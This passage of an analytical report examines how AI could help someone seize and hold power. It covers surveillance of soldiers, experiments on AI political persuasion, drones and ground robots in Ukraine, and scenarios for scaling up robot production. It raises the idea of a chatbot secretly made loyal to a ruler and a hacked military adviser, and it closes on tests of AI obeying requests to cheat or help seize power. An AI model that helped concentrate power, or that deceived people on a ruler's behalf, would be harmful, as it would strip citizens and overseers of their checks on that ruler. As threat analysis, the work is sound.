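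Reliable figures on how many analysts language models replace are scarce, partly because, as Pei points out, the technical details of China's system are secret and most reporting on it relies on purchasing records. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose a ruler wants someone to read every message that 100,000 soldiers and police officers send, at 50 messages each per day. At ten seconds per message, one person can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the job would take about 1,700 people. If a model reads everything and passes on one message in a thousand, and a person spends five minutes on each of those, the job takes about 52 people. If the model is less accurate and passes on one in a hundred, it takes about 520.

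So the reduction in analysts could be very large, but it depends on how often the model raises false alarms and how willing the ruler is to act on its output without human review. A ruler willing to accept many mistakes would need hardly any analysts.

Surveillance analysts can expose a coup, though they rarely stop one. Edward Snowden, a contractor with access to secret files, revealed the American government's surveillance programmes in 2013. A system with 52 analysts has far fewer potential leakers than one with 1,700, and the ruler can choose the 52 more carefully.

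### Watching the enforcers

Pei argues that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule. A ruler in the transition window also has most to fear from insiders, namely the enforcers he plans to replace. AI that reads their messages and tracks their movements could help him in two ways.

Surveillance could catch plots early, making a ruler less likely to fall before he finishes automating force. In the worked comparison of the two orders, a ruler who seizes power first faces a 0.02 monthly risk that defection brings him down, and has a 31% chance of success if automation takes 24 months. If monitoring cut the risk by a quarter, to 0.015, his chance would rise to 35%. Surveillance could also shorten the time he needs, because a ruler who faces fewer protests needs fewer machines before he can dismiss his soldiers. Finishing in 18 months instead of 24 would also give him a 35% chance,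 even at the original risk.

Monitoring also threatens one of the enforcers' main protections. In Myerson's model, captains can hold a ruler to his promises because they notice when he cheats one of them. If monitoring makes it unsafe for officers to talk, they may never learn that the ruler has replaced a distant garrison with robots, or they may learn it but be unable to agree on a response. The ruler could then replace them one unit at a time.

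But disloyalty is hard to detect when it is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 enforcers are ready to turn on the ruler, and that a system catches 90% of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the loyal ones. It will make 900 correct accusations and 4,950 false ones. If the ruler acts on all of them, about 85% of the people he punishes will have been loyal, and the rest of the force will see that loyalty doesn't protect them. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, that lowers what every general can expect from staying loyal, so the purge could create more disloyalty than it removes. If he has each case investigated first, he needs investigators, who are also enforcers.

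Monitoring is better suited to detecting conspiracies, which need communication, than sudden refusals. The colonel who told reinforcements not to cross the bridge in Seoul in 2024 was responding to an order he received that night, so his earlier messages may not have hinted that he would refuse. Officers who are waiting to see which side will win also have no plan to detect.

Officers who know that someone reads their messages will also stop writing what they think. Xu argues that repression likewise teaches citizens to hide their views, which gives a government that wants good information a reason to hide its repression. A ruler who openly monitors his army may deter plots but miss signs of discontent, while one who monitors it secretly risks a scandal among the troops if they find out.

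### Who watches the monitors

The people who carry out a ruler's surveillance can also threaten the ruler. Park Chung-hee, who had taken Seoul with a few thousand men in 1961, relied on a powerful intelligence agency to protect his rule. Its director, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed him at dinner in October 1979.

Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski analyse a milder, everyday version of this problem in *Preventive Repression*. In their model, a ruler needs a security agency to stop opponents from organising, and the agency can exploit its position through politics, using its influence to take some of the benefits of power from him, or through corruption, such as extorting money from businesses. Corruption takes nothing from the ruler directly, but they find that he is still more likely to survive when politics is the agency's only temptation, because opportunities for corruption distort its incentive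 to prevent threats to him.

Replacing most of an agency's staff with AI should reduce both problems, because fewer people could take bribes or demand a ministry. But the remaining staff would have more power. If 52 people run the monitoring of an entire army, a few of them might be able to leave a conspirator's name off a list of suspects or add a rival's, and the ruler could not easily replace them. They could then bargain with him, as an army he depends on could.

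China's answer, according to Pei, is to divide surveillance among several agencies and have party committees at every level oversee them. Weber adds that cameras and AI now give the leadership information that local officials have had no chance to distort. Officials in Hangzhou, for example, would struggle to play down a riot that Beijing can watch live. A ruler could similarly have separate teams run separate AI systems and check each other's results, though each extra team adds people who have to stay loyal.

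A newly installed ruler would have to set up this surveillance while his position was still weak. His best people for watching the army would come from the existing security services, and some of them would have served the government he overthrew. An incumbent who stages a self-coup avoids most of this problem, since he already appoints the heads of the services.

Surveillance is harder to use in the automate-first order. The people who could stop the build-up are auditors, engineers, journalists and legislators, and spying on them would be a crime in most democracies. More people would also have to know about it, and an AI company's contract may forbid using its systems for domestic surveillance. After seizing power, a ruler can spy openly. If monitoring halved the risk of defection in the worked comparison, to 0.01 a month, and left the risk to a build-up unchanged, the automation time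 beyond which seizing power first has better odds would fall from about 20 months to about 15.

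## Experiments on AI persuasion

Surveillance helps a ruler find his opponents, while AI persuasion, if it works, might reduce the number of people who resist a seizure of power and make enforcers more willing to carry one out. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in experiments that mostly follow the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for the statement, and rate their agreement again. The effect is how many points higher their final rating is than that of a control group that had no such conversation.

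### How far one conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants' conversations with the models lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

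Exclusive access to the most powerful AI would help a persuader less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. When the researchers added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, a small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A plotter's opponents could probably obtain a similarly persuasive model.

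These experiments had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 expert debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and offered them prizes of up to £1,000 for winning. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.

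| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied the coached group. The advantage may shrink in face-to-face meetings, such as a general's talk with his commanders, though these studies used only text.

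Because the debaters chose policies on which they expected to be persuasive, the results may also overstate how easily AI could change more deeply held views. An experiment on voting found smaller effects. Nature Asia reports that, before the 2024 election, David Rand and colleagues paired 2,306 American citizens with chatbots that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. That was still roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the previous two elections.

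### How long the change lasts

A month after the first of the three British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that 57% of a chatbot's effect on Americans' views of immigration policy remained after five weeks, about the same as for a video of a teacher explaining his own reasons.

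Much less of the persuasive effect remains after longer gaps. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to people who had argued with the AI or the experts five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated their views again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had preregistered their main experiments but not this follow-up, though it covers a much longer period than the earlier follow-ups.

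How much this fading matters depends on what the persuasion is for. A change in opinion that lasts a couple of days could be enough for the day of a power grab. A ruler who wants people's consent for years would have to keep persuading them, and these studies do not show whether repeated conversations increase the effect or stop working.

### From opinions to actions

A ruler needs people to act, or at least to refrain from acting, and people's opinions are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, people who had talked to the AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Signing required going to a website and entering their name and email address.

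The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Arguing with facts, the best way to change minds, was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If the same holds for larger requests, AI would be better at getting a leader's existing supporters to act than at getting his opponents to help him.

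Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When the participants received another £1 around four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition and giving away a small bonus are real actions, but they carry none of the danger of joining a coup.

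### Arguments fitted to the person

A ruler with extensive surveillance would know a great deal about each person he wanted to persuade, so it matters whether AI can use that knowledge. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024; revised version published in 2025) tested this in online debates with 820 people. When the AI model GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they would move towards its position were 82% higher than with a human debater. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could have been chance. If a human debater won people over 30% of the time, an 82% rise in the odds would make that 44%.

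Larger studies have mostly not found such a big benefit. In the British experiments with 76,977 people, personal information added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Tailored Truths* (2025) debates, personalised arguments did worse than simple ones, although the margins of error were wide and a system that combined personalisation with statistics did best.

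The personal information in the British experiments consisted only of demographic details and a short explanation of the person's views. A security service with years of an officer's messages would know much more, but it could use that knowledge to threaten or bribe him without needing a persuasive AI.

### Outside paid surveys

Nearly all this evidence comes from paid participants. Chen and colleagues separate two steps that such studies combine, reaching people with a political message and then convincing them. In their experiments, two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as convincing as a campaign video. Newer models may be more convincing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements on immigration and the minimum wage.

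Chen and colleagues also estimated that, with the cost of reaching voters included, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Persuading 100,000 voters would cost about $5 million to $7 million instead of $10 million, which would help a campaign but not change it much. They also judged that ordinary methods are much easier to scale up, because few people seek out a political argument with a chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the related point that the number of people a message reaches matters as well as its effect on each of them.

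One experiment tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. University of Zurich researchers had AI systems post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Discussing the experiment with Filan on AXRP, Davidson recalled that the AI's posts came close to the top percentile for persuasiveness. But he was speaking from memory, and Filan expected the study to remain unpublished because the forum bans AI that poses as human. People who post there have also asked to hear opposing arguments, which few supporters of a threatened government would do.

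### The public, officials and soldiers

A person seizing power might want to persuade three groups of people, and he would ask something different of each.

| Audience | What the person seizing power needs | What the experiments have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The public | To keep working and stay off the streets | Views on policies and candidates, petition signatures, small donations |
| Officials | To pay, register and enforce things they may think unlawful | Nothing |
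| Soldiers and police | To use force against fellow citizens, or to stand aside | Nothing |

Even for the public, none of these studies tested whether people would accept a cancelled election or a dissolved parliament. The closest evidence is the change in candidate preference, but voting for someone is very different from letting him stay in office illegally. But a power grab only needs the public to do nothing, so people might not need much persuading. If an AI campaign had made a third of the Germans who went on strike against Kapp's coup in 1920 hesitate, he might have stayed in office longer.

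Officials and soldiers would be taking bigger risks than the participants in these experiments. An official who signs an unlawful order can go to prison if the seizure fails, and a soldier may have to shoot someone. Officials may also already know the arguments. In the expert experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. This is weak evidence that expertise protects people from AI persuasion, since the well-informed participants were ordinary members of the public.

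Average persuasion rates are also a poor guide when a plotter needs particular people. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose, generously, that AI could change people's loyalty to a government at the same 48% rate, and that a plotter needed five commanders who all opposed him. The chance of winning over all five would be 0.48⁵, or under 3%, and any commander who remained unconvinced could report him. Persuasion would help more if the plotter needed only a few officers from a large pool and any of them would do, but he would still have to approach people who might report him.

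### Changing values and changing expectations

The experiments measure whether people come to agree with a position, but a coup may depend more on what officers believe about one another, as Singh found in Ghana. The earlier example of the officer who loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side shows the difference. Let *u* be his support for the plotters on the experiments' scale from 0 to 100. Suppose he also loses something by acting against his beliefs, and that this loss rises evenly from 0 at *u* = 50 to 10 at either end of the scale. He then joins the coup if *p*, his estimate of its chance of success, is greater than 1 − *u*/100.

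An officer with *u* = 20 joins only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance of success. If an AI raised his *u* by 13 points, roughly the shift AI produced on policy questions, the threshold would fall to 67%. Ten months later, with a lasting change of 1.9 points, it would be back to 78%. If he thinks the coup has a 30% chance, he refuses in all three cases. A convincing report that the rest of the garrison has already joined might raise his estimate to 85%, and he would then go along even though his opinion of the coup hadn't changed. Control of information could therefore matter more to a plotter than argument.

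But the formula also implies that values matter more when *u* is low. An officer with *u* = 0 never joins, however certain the coup looks, and one with *u* = 5 needs to be more than 95% sure. In an army made up mostly of such officers, false reports would achieve little until something weakened their attachment to the constitution. Davidson's account of the American military suggests that a plotter there would have to change both values and expectations.

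Talking to officers one at a time is a bad way to change what they expect one another to do. Each officer knows what he was told, but not whether the others heard or believed it. A television broadcast works better because everyone knows everyone else is watching. An AI system used by the whole army could work almost as well if officers knew they were all getting the same answer, as in Forethought's scenario of a hacked military adviser.

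The experiments include one worrying result about false reports. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied. False claims also persuaded about as well as true ones. However, an officer deciding whether to join a coup has far more reason to check what he is told than participants had to check a claim about public policy. To keep him from checking, the plotter would need machines able to shut down the phone networks, or people to do it, who could also refuse.

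### Rival advisers, distrust and access

People targeted by persuasive AI may have AI of their own, and neutral chatbots can inform people without steering them. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues in which nearly 2,900 young Americans without a party used a chatbot that explained where the parties stood. Their knowledge of the parties' positions on issues they cared about improved by about 13 percentage points, while their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. Ash, Galletta and Opocher likewise found in *BallotBot* that a chatbot with the official voter guide helped Californians answer detailed questions about ballot measures.

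This makes it plausible that an independent adviser could help people recognize a false claim, but none of these studies gave the same person both a neutral adviser and a persuasive one, or tested two AI systems arguing opposite sides. If both sides had equally good persuaders, the effects might cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that power could then go to the companies that make the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Someone who had secretly made a popular chatbot loyal to him would have a large audience that had never agreed to listen to him.

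Distrust might protect people from AI persuasion, but telling them that they are talking to a machine does not seem to make them distrustful. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it was introduced as AI as when it posed as a human. Suspicion of bias works better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people suspected it of bias. A chatbot that everyone knows belongs to the president may therefore convince his supporters and few others. Hiding who controls it would avoid this problem until people found out.

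The remaining obstacle is access, since the expert experiments needed a median of 14 minutes of someone's attention and soldiers on alert may not have their phones. Before a seizure of power, rivals, journalists and independent platforms also compete for people's attention. A ruler who has taken over can remove much of that competition by controlling broadcasters and deciding which AI systems are legal. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to cause large, lasting changes in public opinion, and expects larger political effects from cheaper monitoring and from states that build their preferred narratives into AI. Experiments in countries with a free press may therefore be weak evidence about persuasion under a ruler who controls what people can read.

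### Persuasion in the two orders

In the seize-first order, persuasion can first help someone win office lawfully, which would give him command of the enforcers. AI also reduces the number of people he needs for the campaign. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 130 canvassers a year, at 1,800 working hours each. Canvassers can quit when a candidate starts to talk about ignoring the courts, and they can tell others why. If AI does the work, fewer people can quit over his plans or warn the public about them.

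After the seizure, he still needs consent from people he has not yet replaced. In the worked comparison of the two orders, persuasion would reduce *r*, the monthly risk that defection brings him down. The effects of AI persuasion fade, which is a problem because the transition window may last years, but control of the media would let him repeat the message. Public consent could also help with the enforcers, because soldiers who saw no protest might conclude that everyone else accepted the new government. But they would still worry about being replaced, and officers may not believe an AI that tells them their jobs are safe when they can see robots arriving at the next base.

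In the automate-first order, the main audience is much smaller. It includes legislators, procurement officials and generals, who are asked for something lawful, such as money for robots or a rule about who commands them. The person asking needs only to convince them that a foreign threat is urgent, or that a second key to the machines would slow them down dangerously, without turning anyone against the constitution. An AI that can produce dozens of relevant claims in minutes seems well suited to this, especially if the audience is a committee with few expert staff. If persuasion lowered the monthly risk that someone stops the build-up from 0.05 to 0.04, the chance of success over 24 months would rise from 27% to 34%.

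Legislators also have to guess what their colleagues will do, and one who thinks the robots will be approved anyway may not object. But they are harder to mislead about one another than officers on the night of a coup, because they can meet openly and count votes. They can hire their own experts and use their own AI, and they usually have months to decide. If the legislature funds the robots annually, opponents can also make their case again each year, after much of the effect of the previous year's persuasion may have worn off.

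## Armed drones and robots in use

The robots that a president might ask legislators to fund only partly exist so far. The armies fighting in Ukraine use drones and ground robots in enormous numbers, but human operators control nearly all of them, and very few do anything like police work.

### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine made hardly any drones in 2022. In 2025, its forces used more than 200,000 a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy think tank at the London School of Economics, expects Ukraine to make seven million in 2026 and attributes up to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. Many of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset and usually flies into the target.

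Ground robots, small uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks, came later. Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the army to field at least 50,000 that year, Asia Times (2026) reported. Monthly ground-robot missions rose from about 2,900 in November 2025, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Surge Is Real* (2026), to 31,398 in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

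Russia also uses ground robots widely. The count in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) covers January to mid-September, but it is Ukraine's claim about Russian losses.

The vast majority of the Ukrainian missions are supply runs. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and occasionally fight. One held a position for more than a month. Ukrainian forces first captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots in April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warns against reading too much into that attack. Infantry can climb, jump and wade across ground that wheels and tracks cannot cross, and most ground robots still need a constant link to a human driver.

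Jamming can cut a robot's radio link. It does not affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the robot's range, and a blast can sever it. A self-driving robot would need neither link, but it would have to carry expensive computers. So far, ground robots automate only particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Some attack drones can fly the last stretch to a target that the pilot has already picked. Ukraine is also testing AI-assisted gun turrets in combat to shoot down drones. When one of these turrets makes a mistake, the loss is usually a drone, so an army can trust it sooner than a machine that selects human targets.

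### Pilots, technicians and suppliers

About 80,000 members of Ukraine's armed forces take part in drone operations, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Ukrainian commanders and pilots estimate that 25,000 to 40,000 of them are active pilots. At the 2025 rate of use, Ukraine uses two or three drones a month for each person involved in drone operations. Robert Brovdi, a Ukrainian commander, said Russia had 114,000 people in its drone forces by May 2026, up from 86,000 at the start of the year, and was aiming for 168,000, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026).

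Even the simplest attack drones need a small team. In Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organisation, a unit of 106 people provides 30 FPV teams of three or four, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*. Older, larger drones can need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve engineers to repair robots and change their radio frequencies, and most manufacturers send technicians to the front to collect feedback and make upgrades, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

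These numbers come from a war in which both sides jam and hunt each other's machines. A ruler facing unarmed citizens would lose fewer drones and need fewer engineers, unless part of his own army resisted with jammers. But a force built from today's machines would still have thousands of pilots and technicians, so a ruler who built it to replace human enforcers would have recruited new ones.

Remote control does make these enforcers less of an obstacle. A pilot runs little risk and does not face the crowd in person, which may make an order to shoot easier to obey. If he refuses, a commander in the same room can hand the controls to someone else, whereas Colonel Cho held up a whole column in Seoul when he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge. A ruler could also choose a few hundred loyal pilots more easily than a loyal army.

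Suppliers are harder to replace. Ukraine steers some of its robots through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Kyiv Independent reports that in February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Musk to disable the terminals that Russian forces were using, which deprived them of a link that works where jamming blocks ordinary radio. A ruler who controlled his robots through a private company's satellites would need that company's cooperation for as long as he used them.

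### Killing and controlling

Drones and robots have been used almost entirely to kill at a distance or carry things. A new ruler also needs people to guard buildings, staff checkpoints, search houses and hold prisoners, and machines have done much less of that work.

Armed drones and robots have come closest to making arrests on the battlefield. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. Another unit's robots carried captured Russians in the summer of 2026, according to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). But soldiers caught in the open know that a drone can kill them if they run. Arresting a civilian in a block of flats is harder, because it means finding the right door, recognising the right person and restraining someone who may simply sit down.

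| Task | What machines have done in real use | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Killing at a distance | Drones kill soldiers every day in Ukraine; a government task force in Haiti has used explosive drones against gangs since 2025, and has also killed children | Chose the targets and flew the drones |
| Dispersing a crowd | Police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in February 2024 | Flew the drones and manned the barricades |
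| Guarding a place | A ground robot held a Ukrainian position; robot dogs patrol some commercial sites | Operated the robot; answered alarms |
| Staffing a checkpoint | Very little; in 2022 Israel's army installed a remote-controlled gun for tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at a checkpoint in Hebron, as a trial | Fired the gun, checked papers, searched people |
| Taking prisoners | Soldiers have surrendered to drones; robots have carried captives | Disarmed and held them |
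| Arresting civilians | No clear case | Everything |

Police have used a robot to kill, however. During a standoff in 2016, Dallas officers detonated explosives on a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five of their colleagues.

A plotter with today's machines could attack a government far more easily than he could govern. During the seizure, drones might kill leaders or stop troops from moving. During consolidation, a ruler willing to kill could still use drones to force some obedience, because people who expect them to fire may stay at home. But he would give up the appearance of lawful rule that the president in Davidson's scenario tries to keep.

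### What robots cost

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates world output of several kinds of robot. The best source on Ukrainian prices is a commander quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces will need 30,000 ground drones in 2026, says military commander* (2025), who also says that some foreign ground robots cost €160,000 or even €300,000.

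| Machine | Output in 2025 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 4.5 million in Ukraine | About $500 |
| Ground robot, some of them armed | 15,000 delivered in Ukraine | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Robot dog | About 81,000 worldwide | From about $1,600 |
| Humanoid robot | About 16,000 worldwide | From about $13,500, for a child-sized model |

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that this could fall below $1 an hour once factories make humanoids in large numbers. A guard post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, so 10,000 posts would cost about $1.6 billion a year at $18 an hour and about $88 million at $1 an hour.

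Many governments could afford even the higher figure, but they cannot yet buy a robot that does a guard's job. Denain and Rivière note that most current humanoids can do little useful work and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. An hour of robot time at $18 therefore does not yet replace an hour of a guard's work. Production is already high enough for a small force. Yoon sent about 4,700 soldiers and police to the South Korean parliament, and the world made more than three times that many humanoids in 2025.

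### The industrial explosion

If AI could control robots well enough to replace workers, robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to happen in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year with existing physical technology. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves in weeks or days. Until the second stage, factory workers can stop production by striking.

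Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time with a different method. He uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 and records of the equipment each one held. A toy economy with a single product shows the reasoning. Let *s* be the share of output left after paying for materials and repairs, and *k* the value of the buildings and machines needed to produce one unit of output a year. If the economy reinvests all of that remainder, it grows at *s*/*k* a year.

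With the illustrative values *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.6, output doubles in about ten months. If people consume half of what is left, it doubles in 20 months, which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today's economies cannot grow like this because new factories would have no workers. Allowing for construction delays, Binder still gets a doubling time well under two years, and making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive hardly changes it.

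The calculation assumes that AI can do any job a person can do remotely, and that such an AI could also operate machinery. Binder supports the second assumption by arguing that remote work already requires real-time control and physical prediction. Ground robots in Ukraine are still mostly remote-controlled after several years of desperate demand, which is weak evidence against these skills transferring quickly to the physical world. The evidence is weak because the AI Binder assumes does not exist yet, as he acknowledges.

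Other doubts are economic. In a widely cited analysis, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder replies that the analysis essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If one task in 20 still needed humans, Binder says, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That seems right if the remaining task is simple, but less so if it takes years to learn.

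Some readers think Davidson and Hadshar are too cautious. One asked why machines should be limited to the speed at which living things reproduce. Another objected that the best workers may be many times better than average ones, so AI that taught everyone to work like the best could raise output by more than Davidson and Hadshar expect.

For a power grab, the slow start of robot growth may matter more than its eventual speed. If their number doubled every year, 2,000 robots would take ten years to become two million. Faster early growth has to come from ordinary factories with human staff, and Binder thinks the initial boom might draw more people into factories.

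### How long a build-up takes, and who could notice

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that human engineers and managers are in charge, so their figures are a better guide to those early years. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the West can take 6 to 10 months. The parts in shortest supply are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Even if no other industry bought any, world output would be enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

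These figures suggest that build times would vary widely with the goal. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans a factory with 500 staff and a target of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, which Denain and Rivière lower to about 6,000. Once robots could do a guard's work, such a plant could supply enough of them to guard one capital within about a year of opening.

Replacing a large country's police would take much longer. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Even at that rate, replacing China's roughly two million uniformed police would take most of a year's world output or more. Including the three-year build-up, the whole process would last well beyond the roughly 20 months at which the two orders came out level in the earlier illustration.

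Both build times begin only when robots can do the work. Ukraine's experience gives a sense of how long even a country at war takes to adopt simple machines. According to War on the Rocks, the government paid for its first ground robots and opened its first school for operators in November 2024. By May 2026, a year and a half later, 230 military units were using the robots, mostly to carry supplies.

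A build-up of humanoid robots would involve many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. At two million a year, that would be about 8,000 construction workers and 8,000 to 24,000 factory staff, plus everyone who makes the parts. Most of them would have no reason to be suspicious, because a humanoid for a warehouse looks much like one for a police station. The people who could notice something wrong are those who arm the machines, test them and decide whose orders they follow, and there may be only a few hundred of them.

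Because so few factories make reducers, a regulator or a foreign intelligence service could also learn a lot from who is buying them. This would make the secret build-up in Forethought's scenarios hard to hide, unless the company already had a large, legitimate robot business.

### Building in the open

A state at war, or afraid of one, can acquire military robots openly. Zelensky publicly announced his order for 50,000 ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, and the evidence suggests that they do. TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* reports that one Ukrainian brigade intends to replace about 30% of its infantry with ground robots. An auditor or legislator who objected would be supporting a policy under which more people die on supply runs.

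Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect Russia and China to automate their armed forces because their working-age populations are shrinking, they fear falling behind the United States, and their leaders fear their own soldiers. Outsiders could not easily tell these motives apart, since a general staff worried about recruitment and a ruler worried about coups would buy the same machines. If Binder is right about growth, rivals would also be afraid to wait, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output.

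Arms control could reduce the pressure, but inspectors would need to verify how the weapons' software behaves. During the Cold War, inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent test. Foreign inspectors could count a country's robots without learning how they would behave, and the country's own legislators would have the same trouble finding out whom the robots obey.

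Legislators can, however, see who buys and commands the robots. Ukraine has hundreds of drone manufacturers, and its combat units choose some of their own equipment through an online marketplace. More than a hundred brigades have their own drone units. This arrangement is partly an accident of how volunteers built the drone force, but it means that a plotter would have to win over or defeat many commanders. Brovdi says that Russia cannot yet command its drones centrally, but he expects it to put them under a deputy chief of the general staff and to centralise production. A coup could therefore be much harder in one country than in another with the same number of drones.

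Governments also differ in how fast they can build. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, even if they were late to develop the most advanced AI. One reason could be that these regimes can put factories wherever they like and ban strikes. A ruler who seized power before automating force would then get through the transition window sooner than Western construction times suggest. In a democracy, planning disputes and labour law would slow the factories down, giving legislators more time to settle who commands the drones and robots they produce.

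## Whether AI systems would obey the person seizing power

Seizing power with automated force, whether the automation comes before or after the seizure, assumes that AI will carry out instructions that a soldier or official might refuse. Nobody has tested this assumption with armed robots in a real coup. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers asked chatbots and coding assistants to cheat, spy and help people take power.

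### Dishonest instructions

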